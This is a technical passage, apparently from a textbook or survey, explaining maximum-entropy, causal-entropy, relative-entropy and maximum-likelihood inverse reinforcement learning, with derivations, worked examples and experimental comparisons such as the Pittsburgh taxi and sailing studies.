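When many policies match the expert's feature expectations, Ziebart and colleagues choose among them by the principle of maximum entropy. The physicist Edwin Jaynes proposed this principle in 1957 for anyone who has to assign probabilities but knows only a few averages. The entropy of a distribution $P$ over outcomes $x$ is

$$H(P) = -\sum_x P(x)\log P(x).$$

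Entropy is zero when one outcome is certain and largest when all outcomes are equally likely. Jaynes's rule is to choose the distribution with the highest entropy among those that have the known averages. Any other choice would favour some outcomes in ways that the averages do not justify.

Consider the driver who always stays four car lengths behind the car ahead. Suppose the gap can be any whole number from one to seven, and the learner is given only the average, which is four. The distribution with the highest entropy gives each of the seven gaps the same probability. It has the right average, but a driver who followed it would tailgate at one car length on one trip in seven. Maximising entropy therefore selects a single distribution from those with the right average, but not the one that produced the data.

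Another justification for the principle is that it limits the worst-case loss. Suppose a forecaster assigns a probability to each outcome, and the log loss is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the outcome that occurs. An opponent chooses the true distribution from those with the known averages. *Game theory, maximum entropy, minimum discrepancy and robust Bayesian decision theory* (Grünwald and Dawid, 2004) builds on a 1979 result that the maximum-entropy distribution is the forecast with the smallest worst-case expected loss. In the driving example, giving each gap a probability of 1/7 results in a loss of log 7, or about 1.95, whatever the driver does. A forecast of "always four" has no loss against the steady driver, but its loss is infinite against a driver who ever keeps another gap.

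This guarantee covers predictions of behaviour, not the reward behind it. It also protects against the worst case, in which drivers choose their gaps to make the forecast as bad as possible. Real drivers do not do this, and someone who knows that most drivers are consistent has good reason to make a different forecast.

### From matched features to reward weights

Let $f(\tau) = \sum_t \phi(s_t)$ be the feature totals along a trajectory, without discounting, and let $\tilde f$ be their average over the demonstrations. For an environment in which every action has a certain outcome, Ziebart and colleagues look for the distribution over trajectories that solves

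$$\max_P \; -\sum_\tau P(\tau)\log P(\tau) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_\tau P(\tau) f(\tau) = \tilde f, \quad \sum_\tau P(\tau) = 1.$$

The standard way to solve such a problem is to attach a multiplier to each constraint and add the constraints to the objective. With multipliers $\theta$ for the features and $\eta$ for the total probability, this gives

$$-\sum_\tau P(\tau)\log P(\tau) + \theta^\top\Big(\sum_\tau P(\tau) f(\tau) - \tilde f\Big) + \eta\Big(\sum_\tau P(\tau) - 1\Big).$$

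At the maximum, the derivative with respect to each $P(\tau)$ is zero, so $-\log P(\tau) - 1 + \theta^\top f(\tau) + \eta = 0$. Solving for $P(\tau)$ gives

$$P(\tau) = \frac{\exp(\theta^\top f(\tau))}{Z(\theta)}, \qquad Z(\theta) = \sum_{\tau'} \exp(\theta^\top f(\tau')).$$

The sum $Z(\theta)$, called the partition function, makes the probabilities add up to 1. The multipliers $\theta$, one for each feature, were introduced only to enforce feature matching. But $\theta^\top f(\tau)$ has the form of a total linear reward, so we can read $\theta$ as reward weights, even though the derivation never assumed that the expert has a reward. Trajectories with equal reward are equally likely, and one extra unit of reward makes a trajectory about 2.7 times as likely. The same weights also maximise the likelihood of the demonstrations under this model.

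Suppose the expert in the cleaning example cleans the kitchen on 60% of days, cleans the hall on 30%, and leaves the robot on its dock on 10%. The dock has no features, so its reward is zero. The kitchen must be six times as likely as the dock, so its weight is log 6, or 1.79. The hall must be three times as likely as the dock, so its weight is log 3, or 1.10. Zero weights would make all three choices equally likely, so the zero reward does not fit the expert's behavior.

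If the expert never leaves the robot on the dock, no finite weights match the expert's feature averages exactly, because the formula gives every trajectory a nonzero probability. Both weights then grow without limit during fitting. A common remedy is to allow a small mismatch, which has the same effect as penalizing the sum of the weights' absolute values.

Once the features match, Abbeel and Ng's guarantee applies, and the learner earns as much as the expert under any linear reward. In an early abstract on the method, Ziebart and colleagues claimed that this holds "even when that exact reward function is unrecoverable" from the data, which is a more modest claim than saying they had found the expert's reward.

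### Computing the weights

The number of trajectories grows exponentially with their length, so adding them up one by one is hopeless. Ziebart and colleagues use a recursion over states instead:

1. **Backward pass.** Set $Z(s) = 1$ for every state where a trajectory can end. Then work backwards with $Z(s,a) = \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, e^{\theta^\top\phi(s)} Z(s')$ and $Z(s) = \sum_a Z(s,a)$. After enough rounds, $Z(s)$ holds the summed exponentiated rewards of all the ways to continue from $s$.
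2. **Action probabilities.** In each state, take action $a$ with probability $\pi(a \mid s) = Z(s,a)/Z(s)$.
3. **Forward pass.** Begin with the distribution of starting states and push it through the policy and the transitions, $D_{t+1}(s') = \sum_{s,a} D_t(s)\,\pi(a \mid s)\,P(s' \mid s,a)$. Add up the $D_t(s)$ over time to get the expected number of visits $D(s)$.
4. **Gradient.** Compute the expert's feature totals minus the model's, $\tilde f - \sum_s D(s)\phi(s)$, move the weights a little in that direction, and start again.

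If the taxi drivers cover more motorway miles than the model predicts, the update raises the weight on motorways. The weights stop changing when the drivers' totals match the model's. Maximum margin planning similarly compares the teacher's path with a single best path, but the comparison here is with an average over all paths, which changes smoothly with the weights. When each action has only one possible outcome, the problem has no local maxima below the global maximum, so the updates lead to the best weights.

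### Twenty-five taxi drivers in Pittsburgh

Ziebart and colleagues tested the method on the routes of 25 Yellow Cab drivers, whom they tracked by GPS for 12 weeks. The drivers covered over 100,000 miles in more than 3,000 hours. Fitting the GPS traces to a road map produced about 13,000 trips. The researchers discarded roughly 30% of these as too short, too circular or too noisy, then trained on a fifth of the rest and tested on the other 7,403. The map had over 300,000 road segments, which served as states, and 900,000 possible moves between them. Twenty-two features recorded the miles driven on roads of each type, speed and number of lanes, and the number of turns of each kind.

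Each model predicted the route of a test trip from its start and destination. The three baselines were maximum margin planning, the Boltzmann-rational model, and a model that picked the fastest route.

| Model | Distance shared with the real route | Trips at least 90% correct | Average log probability of a route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 72.38% | 43.12% | – |
| Maximum margin planning | 75.29% | 46.56% | – |
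| Boltzmann-rational, most likely path | 77.30% | 50.37% | −7.91 |
| Boltzmann-rational, cheapest path | 77.74% | 50.75% | – |
| Maximum entropy | 78.79% | 52.98% | −6.85 |

Maximum entropy did best on every measure, and the differences were statistically significant. It beat the Boltzmann-rational model by only about one percentage point of distance, but the difference in log probability means it made a typical route nearly three times as likely.

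The Boltzmann-rational model assigns probabilities to the actions available at each junction, whereas the maximum-entropy model assigns them to whole paths. Suppose three equally good roads lead from A to B. At the first junction, the driver can take road 3 or a street that later splits into roads 1 and 2. A Boltzmann-rational driver is equally likely to take either option at each junction, so road 3 gets 50% of trips and roads 1 and 2 get 25% each. On the way back, the junctions come in a different order and the percentages change. The maximum-entropy model gives each road a third of the trips in both directions.

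The experiment is good evidence that the model predicts routes in the city where it was trained. It doesn't show whether the weights describe what the drivers cared about, because nobody had measured that. It also doesn't test what happens when actions have uncertain outcomes, since a car that turns left onto a street always ends up on that street.

### When outcomes depend on chance

To handle uncertain outcomes, Ziebart and colleagues multiplied the weight of each trajectory by the probability of the chance events in it:

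$$P(\tau) \approx \frac{1}{Z(\theta)}\, e^{\theta^\top f(\tau)} \prod_t P(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t).$$

This approximation is meant for cases where randomness has a limited effect on behaviour, and it can fail badly elsewhere. Suppose an agent chooses once between a safe action with a reward of 1 and a gamble with a reward of 3 or −3, each equally likely. The gamble's average reward is 0, so a sensible agent prefers the safe action. If the reward has a weight of 1, the model gives the safe action a weight of $e^1 \approx 2.72$ and the gamble a weight of $\tfrac12 e^3 + \tfrac12 e^{-3} \approx 10.07$. The model therefore assigns the gamble a probability of $10.07/12.79 \approx 0.79$.

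The formula wrongly treats luck as something the agent can choose. Winning has $e^6$, or about 400, times the weight of losing, so according to the model nearly every gamble wins. The size of the loss therefore hardly matters, and the probability of gambling would still be 0.79 if losing gave a reward of −100 instead of −3. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022) makes the same point with a shortcut that has an even chance of ending in a penalty of 100. The model penalizes a lucky outcome only by adding the logarithm of its probability to the reward, and a high enough reward outweighs any such penalty.

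The same fault distorts what a learner infers. For example, a cautious demonstrator might gamble 27% of the time and earn 0.73 on average. The trajectory model can match that average with a weight on pay of just 0.05, because it gives gambles a win probability of about 58%. But an agent that follows the model's action probabilities would gamble 49% of the time and, with a fair coin, earn 0.51 on average. Matching the expert's features in the model therefore doesn't guarantee that the learner earns as much as the expert.

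### Causal entropy and the soft Bellman equations

Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey (2010), in *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, fixed the problem by changing which entropy the learner maximises. An agent knows the past when it acts but not the outcomes still to come. Causal entropy therefore measures only the randomness of each action given what the agent has seen so far. In a Markov decision process, and with the discounting that Gleave and Toyer include, it is

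$$H(A \,\|\, S) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[-\sum_t \gamma^t \log \pi(a_t \mid s_t)\Big].$$

The entropy of whole trajectories is the causal entropy plus the entropy of the environment's transitions. Maximising the total gives the agent a bonus for actions with unpredictable results. An agent with no preferences about pay would then take the gamble two times in three, because the gamble has two possible outcomes and the safe action has one. If it maximised only causal entropy, it would choose each action half the time.

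The learner now looks for the policy with the highest causal entropy among those that match the expert's feature expectations. As before, multipliers $\theta$ enforce the match. For fixed $\theta$, what remains is to maximise expected reward plus the entropy bonus, $\mathbb{E}_\pi[\sum_t \gamma^t(\theta^\top\phi(s_t,a_t) - \log\pi(a_t \mid s_t))]$. Gleave and Toyer solve this by differentiating with respect to every action probability. Working backwards from the last step gives the same answer:

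1. At the last step, the agent in state $s$ picks action probabilities that maximise $\sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\,[\theta^\top\phi(s,a) - \log \pi(a \mid s)]$. Setting the derivative to zero, with the probabilities adding up to 1, makes $\pi(a \mid s)$ proportional to $\exp(\theta^\top\phi(s,a))$. The value of the maximum is $\log\sum_a \exp(\theta^\top\phi(s,a))$. Call it $V(s)$.
2. One step earlier, an action brings its own reward plus the discounted average of $V$ over the next states. Call this total $Q(s,a)$. The agent faces the same maximisation as before, with $Q(s,a)$ in place of the reward.
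3. Repeating the argument back to the start gives the soft Bellman equations:

$$Q(s,a) = \theta^\top\phi(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}[V(s')], \qquad V(s) = \log\sum_a e^{Q(s,a)}, \qquad \pi(a \mid s) = e^{Q(s,a) - V(s)}.$$

These equations resemble the ordinary Bellman equations, which describe an optimal agent, but have the logarithm of a sum in place of $\max_a Q(s,a)$. That logarithm is a "soft" maximum, close to the largest value when one action is much better than the rest and somewhat above it when several actions are nearly tied for best. Because of this resemblance, Gleave and Toyer call it "(somewhat) justified" to interpret the multipliers as weights of a reward function.

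In the gamble, $Q$ is 1 for the safe action and 0 for the risky one, so the agent gambles with probability $1/(1+e) \approx 0.27$. Its soft value is $\log(e + 1) \approx 1.31$, the sum of 0.73 in expected reward and 0.58 in entropy. The cautious demonstrator described above acted in exactly this way, and the causal model recovers the correct weight of 1. If the bad outcome had a reward of −100, the probability of gambling would be almost zero.

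The two recursions differ only in how they value the future. The 2008 backward pass uses $\log \mathbb{E}_{s'}[e^{V(s')}]$, whereas the causal version uses $\mathbb{E}_{s'}[V(s')]$. The first is never smaller than the second, and the two are equal when the outcome is certain, so the taxi results are the same under either version. The difference between the two values measures the agent's unfounded optimism in the 2008 version. In the gamble, it is $\log 10.07 - 0 \approx 2.31$.

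The gradient is still the expert's feature totals minus the model's, but the model's totals are now ones a real agent could collect. Ziebart and colleagues also prove that the new policy minimizes the worst-case log loss when predicting each action from what has happened so far, a guarantee that the earlier treatment of chance lacks.

They tested the method on a simulated helicopter with random disturbances. They generated five flights of 100 steps from an optimal hovering controller, adding noise to the actions to make the demonstrations suboptimal. Maximum margin planning did poorly, because no cost function of the allowed form made such flights optimal. The best controller for the cost function they recovered with causal entropy did at least as well as the demonstrations under the true cost, and often better. The test suited the method because the demonstrator's errors were random noise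 around a good policy, and a pilot who made the same mistake every time would be harder to learn from.

### Staying close to a reference policy

Maximum entropy prefers behaviour that is as random as the constraints allow. One can instead prefer behaviour that is as close as possible to some known policy. Boularias, Kober and Peters (2011), in *Relative Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, minimise the relative entropy

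$$\sum_\tau P(\tau)\log\frac{P(\tau)}{Q(\tau)},$$

where $Q$ is the distribution over trajectories that a baseline policy produces. Relative entropy is zero when the two distributions are equal and grows as they diverge. The feature totals have to match only to within a margin $\epsilon_i$ for each feature, and more demonstrations shrink the margin. The same steps as before lead to $P(\tau) = Q(\tau)\exp(\theta^\top f(\tau))/Z(\theta)$, so the reward weights describe how the expert departs from the baseline.

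Boularias and colleagues estimate the gradient from sampled trajectories, so their method works without a model of the environment. On a 50 × 50 grid, it learned a reward similar to the expert's from ten demonstrations and only ten additional random trajectories. Maximum entropy first had to learn the transition probabilities, learned them badly, and never found the reward for reaching the goal. On a simulated racetrack, where the transitions were easy to learn, both methods came close to the expert. So the advantage on the grid came from avoiding a bad model of the environment, and the choice of baseline may have had little to do with it.

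Snoswell, Singh and Ye (2021), in *Revisiting Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show that the 2008 formula for chance outcomes can be derived rigorously by minimising relative entropy to the environment's transition probabilities. When all trajectories have the same length, this is the same as using a baseline policy that acts uniformly at random. But the derivation allows any distribution over trajectories, including ones that no policy could produce, so it does not fix the problem in the gamble example.

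Snoswell and colleagues also prove that the 2008 algorithm and a 2010 revision only approximate the formula's visit counts when outcomes are uncertain. Their proof uses an environment in which every action leads to a state drawn uniformly at random. There the published algorithms give every state the same number of visits whatever the reward, while the formula gives more visits to states with high rewards. But an agent in that environment cannot influence where it lands, so its real visits would not depend on the reward either. The exact algorithm therefore computes a distribution that no agent could produce there.

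The exact algorithm nevertheless learned much better rewards in their tests. One test used FrozenLake, a 4 × 4 grid of slippery ice with holes. The researchers measured the value an agent loses by optimising the learned reward instead of the true one, summed over all states. With 50 demonstrations, the loss was 55 for the exact algorithm, 634 for the 2008 version and 597 for the revision. Even with many more demonstrations, the exact algorithm's loss did not reach zero until the researchers removed the unsuccessful attempts. Even an optimal agent reaches the goal only about 82% of the time, because the ice is slippery. If a model treats accidental slips as deliberate moves, a slip into a hole counts as evidence that the hole is attractive, which may explain why removing the failures helped. The comparison did not include causal entropy, the more obvious way to handle random slips.

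A second test used taxi routes in Porto, Portugal, on a map of 292,604 road segments. The exact algorithm predicted routes better than a rule of always taking the shortest one. The 2008 algorithm and a model with random weights both did much worse than that rule. Random transitions cannot explain this, because the roads were deterministic. The Pittsburgh study had limited its model to a fixed class of reasonably good paths, which may have protected it from the same problem.

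### A version for large populations

Recent work has applied causal entropy to settings with many interacting agents. A mean-field game is a model of a very large population in which each agent responds to the overall distribution of the others, as a commuter responds to traffic rather than to particular cars. In *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games with Average Reward*, Alkır, Saldı and colleagues (2026) assume that the learner knows the expert population's long-run distribution and its average features, and look for the policy with the highest causal entropy that reproduces both.

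The model uses long-run average reward, without discounting. With discounting, each round of the soft Bellman equations shrinks the error in the values by at least the factor $\gamma$, so repeated rounds converge to one answer. Without discounting, that argument fails, and the values are fixed only up to an added constant. Alkır and colleagues restore the shrinkage by subtracting from the transition probabilities a part common to all states and actions. They also make the linear-reward problem convex by rewriting it in terms of occupancy measures; Gleave and Toyer note that it is not convex in the policy itself. In simulations of malware spread and consumer choice, the recovered policies closely matched the expert's.

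### Is the choice unbiased?

Alkır and colleagues call the maximum-entropy policy "the least biased explanation of the data", a common description that goes back to Jaynes. The description is accurate only relative to several decisions the designer has already made.

The first of these is the list of features. If the average gap is the only feature, the driver who always keeps four car lengths gets a weight of zero on distance, so the model has no preference between gaps even though the driver is very consistent. With a separate feature for each gap, the model predicts four car lengths every time. Both models have the highest entropy that their constraints allow.

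The reference distribution matters just as much. In the cleaning example, maximum entropy gave the kitchen a weight of 1.79 and the hall 1.10. If we measure relative entropy from a baseline robot that cleans the kitchen on 80% of days and splits the rest evenly between the hall and the dock, the same expert's kitchen weight falls to −0.29, while the hall weight stays at 1.10. The expert now appears to dislike cleaning the kitchen, even though it does so more often than anything else, because the baseline cleans the kitchen even more often.

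Plain maximum entropy also has a reference distribution, which is uniform over trajectories, so its results depend on how the designer divides behaviour into trajectories. If two roads are equally good, each gets half the trips. But if the map shows a traffic island on the second road that drivers can pass on either side, there are three equally good paths, two of them on the second road, and that road gets two thirds of the trips.

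A similar effect makes the results depend on the horizon. On a grid with four moves per step, the number of paths quadruples with each extra step. If paths can have up to ten steps and the reward is zero, the model therefore gives ten-step paths about three quarters of the probability. Suppose the only feature is the number of steps, and the expert's paths average 5.5 steps. To match that average, the model needs a reward of −1.39 per step, which only cancels the greater number of long paths. If the designer raises the limit to twenty steps, the same demonstrations imply a reward of about −1.57 per step. With no limit, the partition function can be infinite even when every reward is negative, as Ziebart and colleagues warned in 2008.

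Gleave and Toyer describe a related fault in software. Many simulated tasks end early when the robot falls over, and many programs implicitly give zero reward for everything after that. If the reward model can only produce positive rewards, the robot learns to stay upright whatever the demonstrations were. In Hopper, a task with a one-legged robot, a constant positive reward for every step before a fall is enough to produce seemingly competent behaviour. Gleave and Toyer recommend comparing algorithms in environments where every episode has the same length.

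The criterion maximises entropy over behaviour, not over rewards. The method returns one set of weights and no measure of their uncertainty, although Snoswell and colleagues write of finding the "most non-committal" reward consistent with the demonstrations. If the features must match exactly, three demonstrations produce the same weights as three thousand with the same feature averages. The weights may also not be unique. In Abbeel and Ng's driving simulator, the five features for the car's position always add up to 1, so adding the same number to all five weights doesn't change any probability on trips of a fixed length. To prove that their solution is unique, Alkır and colleagues need a condition that rules out such overlaps between features.

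The reward can also be extreme, rather than non-committal, where data are missing. Consider again the driver who never uses the hard shoulder, and suppose the shoulder has its own feature. Matching that feature exactly requires the model never to use the shoulder either, so the feature's weight falls towards minus infinity. A penalty on large weights would keep the weight finite, but its value would then depend on the strength of the penalty as well as on the driver.

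## Choosing the cost function that makes the demonstrations most likely

Ziebart and colleagues used the principle of maximum entropy to derive weights that also maximise the likelihood of the demonstrations. Maximum-likelihood methods maximise the likelihood directly, calculating it from a model of how a demonstrator with a given cost function would behave.

The likelihood of a cost function is the probability of the data given the cost function, $P(D \mid c)$, not the probability that the cost function is the true one, $P(c \mid D)$. In an example from Vroman, a demonstrator crosses a 5 × 5 grid by a shortest path that avoids the puddles. The best reward ranks the goal above dry ground and dry ground above puddles, and its likelihood is 0.1662. A demonstrator with this reward would therefore take exactly this path about one time in six, but this doesn't mean that the reward has a one-in-six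 chance of being correct. The likelihoods of different rewards need not add up to 1, and converting them into probabilities that each reward is correct requires a prior, as in Bayesian methods.

The same example shows why likelihood is a stricter test than optimality. A reward for the goal alone also makes the dry path optimal, but it spreads the probability over all the shortest paths, including the wet ones. A penalty for puddles shifts probability from the wet paths to the dry one. Maximum likelihood therefore favours rewards that explain why the demonstrator did not do something else.

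When the demonstrator's choices are the only thing that depends on the reward, the log-likelihood is a sum over the recorded choices:

$$\log P(D \mid R) = \sum_{(s,a) \in D} \log \pi_R(a \mid s) + \text{constant}.$$

The constant contains the probabilities of the starting states and transitions, so good or bad luck after an action doesn't affect the estimate. This is an advantage over the 2008 maximum-entropy formula for chance outcomes.

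### Three models of the demonstrator

The likelihood depends on the behaviour model $\pi_R$. One option is a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator, whose action probabilities depend on the optimal action values $Q^*$. Vroman (then Babeş-Vroman), Marivate, Subramanian and Littman published a maximum-likelihood method of this kind in 2011. Vroman's thesis changes the model slightly, replacing the maximum over next actions in the Bellman equation with an average weighted by the demonstrator's choice probabilities. This smooths out the kinks that the maximum causes in the likelihood, where its slope is undefined. However, the action values are no longer strictly optimal, since they allow for later mistakes.

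For a soft-optimal demonstrator, the action values come from the soft Bellman equations instead, so an action that leads to several good options is worth more than one that leads to a single good option.

Control engineers often use a third model, in which the demonstrator plans one optimal trajectory and the recording shows a noisy version of it. Menner and Zeilinger (2020), in *Maximum Likelihood Methods for Inverse Learning of Optimal Controllers*, assume that the recorded control inputs $U$ follow a Gaussian distribution around the optimal inputs $V_\theta$:

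$$\hat\theta = \arg\max_\theta \; p(U \mid V_\theta), \qquad V_\theta = \arg\min_{V} \; \theta^\top \phi(V) \;\; \text{subject to} \;\; g(V) \le 0.$$

Here $\theta^\top\phi(V)$ is the cost of a sequence of inputs, and $g$ expresses limits such as the greatest force a motor can produce. If the noise is Gaussian, the best weights are those whose optimal inputs are closest to the recorded ones in squared distance, adjusted for the amount of noise in each input.

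To solve this, Menner and Zeilinger replace the inner minimisation with the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker conditions, which any optimum must satisfy in well-behaved problems. Roughly, these conditions say that at the optimum, either the cost has no downhill direction or the limits block every downhill direction. Noise makes it hard to tell which limits were active, because a recorded input of 0.98 may come from a planned input of exactly 1, the maximum. The algorithm therefore has to consider different combinations of active limits. For each limit, it computes the highest likelihood possible for inputs that touch that limit. If this is no higher than the likelihood already found with no active limits, it discards that limit.

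An older method inserts the recorded inputs directly into the optimality conditions and looks for the weights that violate them least. Halving all the weights halves the violation, so this method favours a cost of zero. The likelihood instead measures the distance between the recorded inputs and the optimal ones, which does not change when the cost is rescaled. A zero cost still fits perfectly, because it makes every sequence of inputs optimal, including the recorded one. Menner and Zeilinger fix one weight at 1 in their simulations because the scale is arbitrary, and this also rules out the zero cost.

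A simulation study compared the older method with two likelihood methods on a linear and a nonlinear system, with 1,000 trials at each combination of noise levels. The error was the difference between the inputs that the learned and true costs produce. All three methods were exact without noise, but the older method's error grew fastest as noise increased. The most accurate method also treated the recorded starting state as uncertain. It took a median of 3.07 seconds on the linear system, compared with 1.19 seconds for the simpler likelihood method and 0.15 seconds for the older one. The simulated noise was Gaussian, as the likelihood methods assume.

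Human movement needs a more complicated likelihood, because stronger muscle commands produce more variable movements and people perceive their own position imperfectly. *Inverse Optimal Control Adapted to the Noise Characteristics* (Schultheis, Straub and Rothkopf, 2021) includes both effects. The experimenter sees the movement but not what the person believed about it, so the method has to estimate that belief. At each moment, it uses the estimate to predict the next position, calculates how probable the recorded position was under that prediction, and updates the estimate. Multiplying these probabilities gives the likelihood, and the method chooses the weights on effort and on the goals of the task that maximise it.

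The models differ in how the cost of an error affects its probability. Boltzmann-rational and soft-optimal demonstrators make high-cost errors less often than low-cost ones. In Menner and Zeilinger's model, the probability of a deviation depends only on its size, not its cost. This assumption suits errors of execution, such as a trembling hand, better than errors of judgment, such as a poor choice of route.

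### Why zero loses and infinity wins

Suppose a demonstrator makes ten choices, each among four actions. Under a zero reward, a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator picks at random, so the log-likelihood is $10 \log \tfrac14 = -13.9$. A reward that gives each chosen action a probability of 0.9 has a log-likelihood of $10 \log 0.9 = -1.05$. The recorded choices are about 366,000 times as probable under this reward as under the zero reward, so maximum likelihood excludes the zero reward without a special rule.

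Another problem is that no finite reward maximises the likelihood when the demonstrator is perfectly consistent. In the same calculation, with $\beta = 1$, the chosen action has probability 0.9 when it is worth $\log 27$, or about 3.3, more than each of the others. Doubling the reward doubles this gap and raises the log-likelihood to −0.04. Scaling the reward up further brings the log-likelihood closer to its upper bound of 0 without reaching it.

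When the demonstrations are perfectly consistent, many different rewards make every recorded action strictly better than its alternatives. Scaling up any of these rewards brings the log-likelihood arbitrarily close to its upper limit of 0. Maximum likelihood therefore excludes little more than Ng and Russell's inequality did. It removes rewards with ties, such as the zero reward, but gives no reason to prefer one of the remaining rewards to another.

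The learner needs some inconsistency in the data to estimate the scale of the reward, which reflects how strongly the demonstrator prefers one action to another. Suppose the ten choices all occur in the same state, and the demonstrator picks one action nine times and another once. If the three less popular actions are equally good, the gap that maximizes the likelihood is $\log 27$, and the log-likelihood is −4.3. Doubling the reward now lowers it to −6.6, because the single exception becomes too improbable.

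When the demonstrator's choices are all consistent, something else has to stop the growth. One option is to subtract a penalty of $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}x^2$ from the log-likelihood, where $x$ is the gap between the chosen action and the others. For the ten consistent choices, $\lambda = 0.1$ gives a gap of 4.2 and $\lambda = 1$ gives 2.3. These gaps imply error rates of about 4% and 23%, though the demonstrator made no errors. A Gaussian prior on the gap would have the same effect. Another option is to fix the total size of the weights. *On the Performance of Maximum Likelihood Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ratia, Montesano and Martinez-Cantin, 2012) requires the weights to be non-negative and sum to 1. The learner then estimates only their relative sizes, and the designer sets $\beta$, which determines how consistent the demonstrator is assumed to be.

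### Following the gradient

No formula gives the best weights directly, so the learner improves them step by step. For a linear reward and a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator, each recorded choice contributes

$$\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s) = \beta\Big(\Phi(s,a) - \sum_b \pi_\theta(b \mid s)\,\Phi(s,b)\Big),$$

where $\Phi(s,a)$ is the expected discounted total of each feature when the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$ and acts optimally afterwards. The gradient compares what follows from the chosen action with the average over all the actions the model expected. If turning left leads to 8 motorway miles, turning right leads to 2, and the model gives each turn a probability of one half, the average is 5. A driver who turns left then adds $3\beta$ to the gradient for the motorway weight.

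The procedure has four steps:

1. Start with arbitrary weights $\theta$.
2. Solve the MDP for the reward $\theta^\top\phi$, which gives the action values and the choice probabilities.
3. Compute $\Phi$ and add up the contributions of all the recorded choices.
4. Move the weights a little in the direction of the total and return to step 2.

The gradient is complicated by the fact that changing the weights can also change the optimal policy, on which $\Phi$ depends. Except at weights where two actions tie for best, however, a very small change in the weights does not change the optimal policy, so the learner can compute the gradient as if the policy were fixed. The repeated planning is still slow, and the procedure may stop at a local maximum.

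A likelihood also helps when the demonstrations come from several people with different goals, the subject of the 2011 paper. The learner keeps one reward for each assumed goal. It calculates how probable each trajectory is under each reward, and uses this to estimate which goal the trajectory came from. It then refits each reward, giving more weight to the trajectories that probably belong to it, and repeats both steps. Feature matching has no direct equivalent because it matches averages over trajectories and doesn't assign a probability to each one.

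### How well the method performs

Ratia and colleagues compared maximum likelihood with Syed and Schapire's game-theoretic method and with policy matching, which minimises the squared difference between the learner's action probabilities and the expert's. They first tested all three on grids with a deliberate structure, because they had noticed that when researchers choose rewards at random, an algorithm often needs only to find the best square to score well.

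In one grid, the best corner lay at the end of a narrow passage beside a pit. The expert earned 0.996, maximum likelihood earned 0.987, and the other two methods each earned more than 0.95. In the other grid, the agent had to follow paths to a goal, and all three methods did nearly as well as the expert.

The differences between the methods were much clearer on a sailing task. The boat must reach a goal quickly while the wind changes at random. Sailing straight into the wind has a cost of 100,000, compared with 1 to 4 for any other heading. Each method had 5,120 expert trajectories and ran for 100 rounds. Ratia and colleagues also tried two faster ways to compute $\Phi$. One solves a system of linear equations, and the other stops the recursion after one step. The table gives averages over ten runs.

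| Method | Total reward, full recursion | Total reward, linear equations | Total reward, single step | States with the expert's action, full recursion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | −11.76 | −11.76 | −11.76 | 100% |
| Maximum likelihood | −11.76 | −11.76 | −11.76 | 93.9% |
| Policy matching | −1,630 | −2,035 | −416 | 90.9% |
| Game-theoretic method | −15,440 | −395 | −16,814 | 83.9% |

Maximum likelihood performed as well as the expert with every version of the gradient, and the shortcuts reduced its running time from 332 seconds to 53 and 35. Policy matching agreed with the expert in almost as many states but performed far worse, because a few of its mistakes sent the boat into the wind. Agreement with the expert's actions is therefore a poor measure of success when some mistakes are very harmful.

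The table is good evidence that maximum likelihood works on this task, but weak evidence that the game-theoretic criterion is worse. Syed and Schapire's guarantee applies to a mixture of policies, whereas Ratia and colleagues judged every method by the best policy for its final reward. They also could not explain why the game-theoretic method did so much better with one approximation than with the full calculation.

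Vroman compared seven methods on a smaller version of Abbeel and Ng's grid, with 16 × 16 squares, 16 regions with random rewards, and trajectories of at most 60 steps. Maximum likelihood and policy matching did best once they had enough demonstrations. Maximum causal entropy gave its largest weight to the region with the second-highest true reward, and the log-likelihood of the demonstrations under its weights was only about −200.

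Several choices in this test favoured maximum likelihood. Vroman ran maximum causal entropy for 100 rounds and the other methods for 1,000, but tried several numbers of rounds for maximum likelihood and kept the best. When a method returned a reward, Vroman turned it into behaviour with the Boltzmann-rational model that maximum likelihood used. The rewards were also random, a design that Ratia and colleagues considered uninformative, and each result averaged only five runs.

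### Estimating the partition function by sampling

All these procedures solve a planning problem at every step, which is impractical for a robot arm with continuous positions and unknown physics. Finn, Levine and Abbeel (2016), in *Guided Cost Learning*, developed a method for such robots. They use the trajectory model $P(\tau) = \exp(-c_\theta(\tau))/Z$, with a neural network as the cost function $c_\theta$. For $N$ demonstrations $\tau_i$, they minimise the negative log-likelihood,

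$$\frac1N \sum_{i=1}^{N} c_\theta(\tau_i) + \log Z, \qquad Z \approx \frac1M \sum_{j=1}^{M} \frac{\exp(-c_\theta(\tau_j))}{q(\tau_j)}.$$

The first term falls when the cost of the demonstrations falls. The partition function $Z$ rises when the cost of any trajectories falls, so assigning a low cost to every trajectory brings no advantage. The learner estimates $Z$ from $M$ sampled trajectories $\tau_j$. It divides each trajectory's contribution by $q(\tau_j)$, the probability of drawing that trajectory, to correct for some trajectories being sampled more often than others. In a small test with a known true distribution, Finn and colleagues found that the method failed to recover a good cost function without this correction.

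Cheap trajectories contribute most to $Z$, so the samples should come mainly from them. The learner does not know in advance which trajectories are cheap, and it therefore improves the sampler and the cost function together:

1. Run the current policy on the robot and record some trajectories.
2. Add them to all the earlier samples and use the whole collection to update the cost function.
3. Improve the policy a little under the new cost function, without letting it change too fast.
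4. Repeat, and at the end keep both the cost function and the policy.

Sampling introduces another way for the objective to become unbounded. If no sample lies near the demonstrations, the network can lower their cost indefinitely without changing the estimate of $Z$, even though the true $Z$ would rise. Finn and colleagues report that this happens often when the batches of samples are small. They add the demonstrations to the samples, so that lowering the demonstrations' cost also raises the estimate. Because a network with thousands of parameters can fit 30 demonstrations in many ways, they also penalise costs that change abruptly along a trajectory and encourage the cost to fall steadily during a demonstration.

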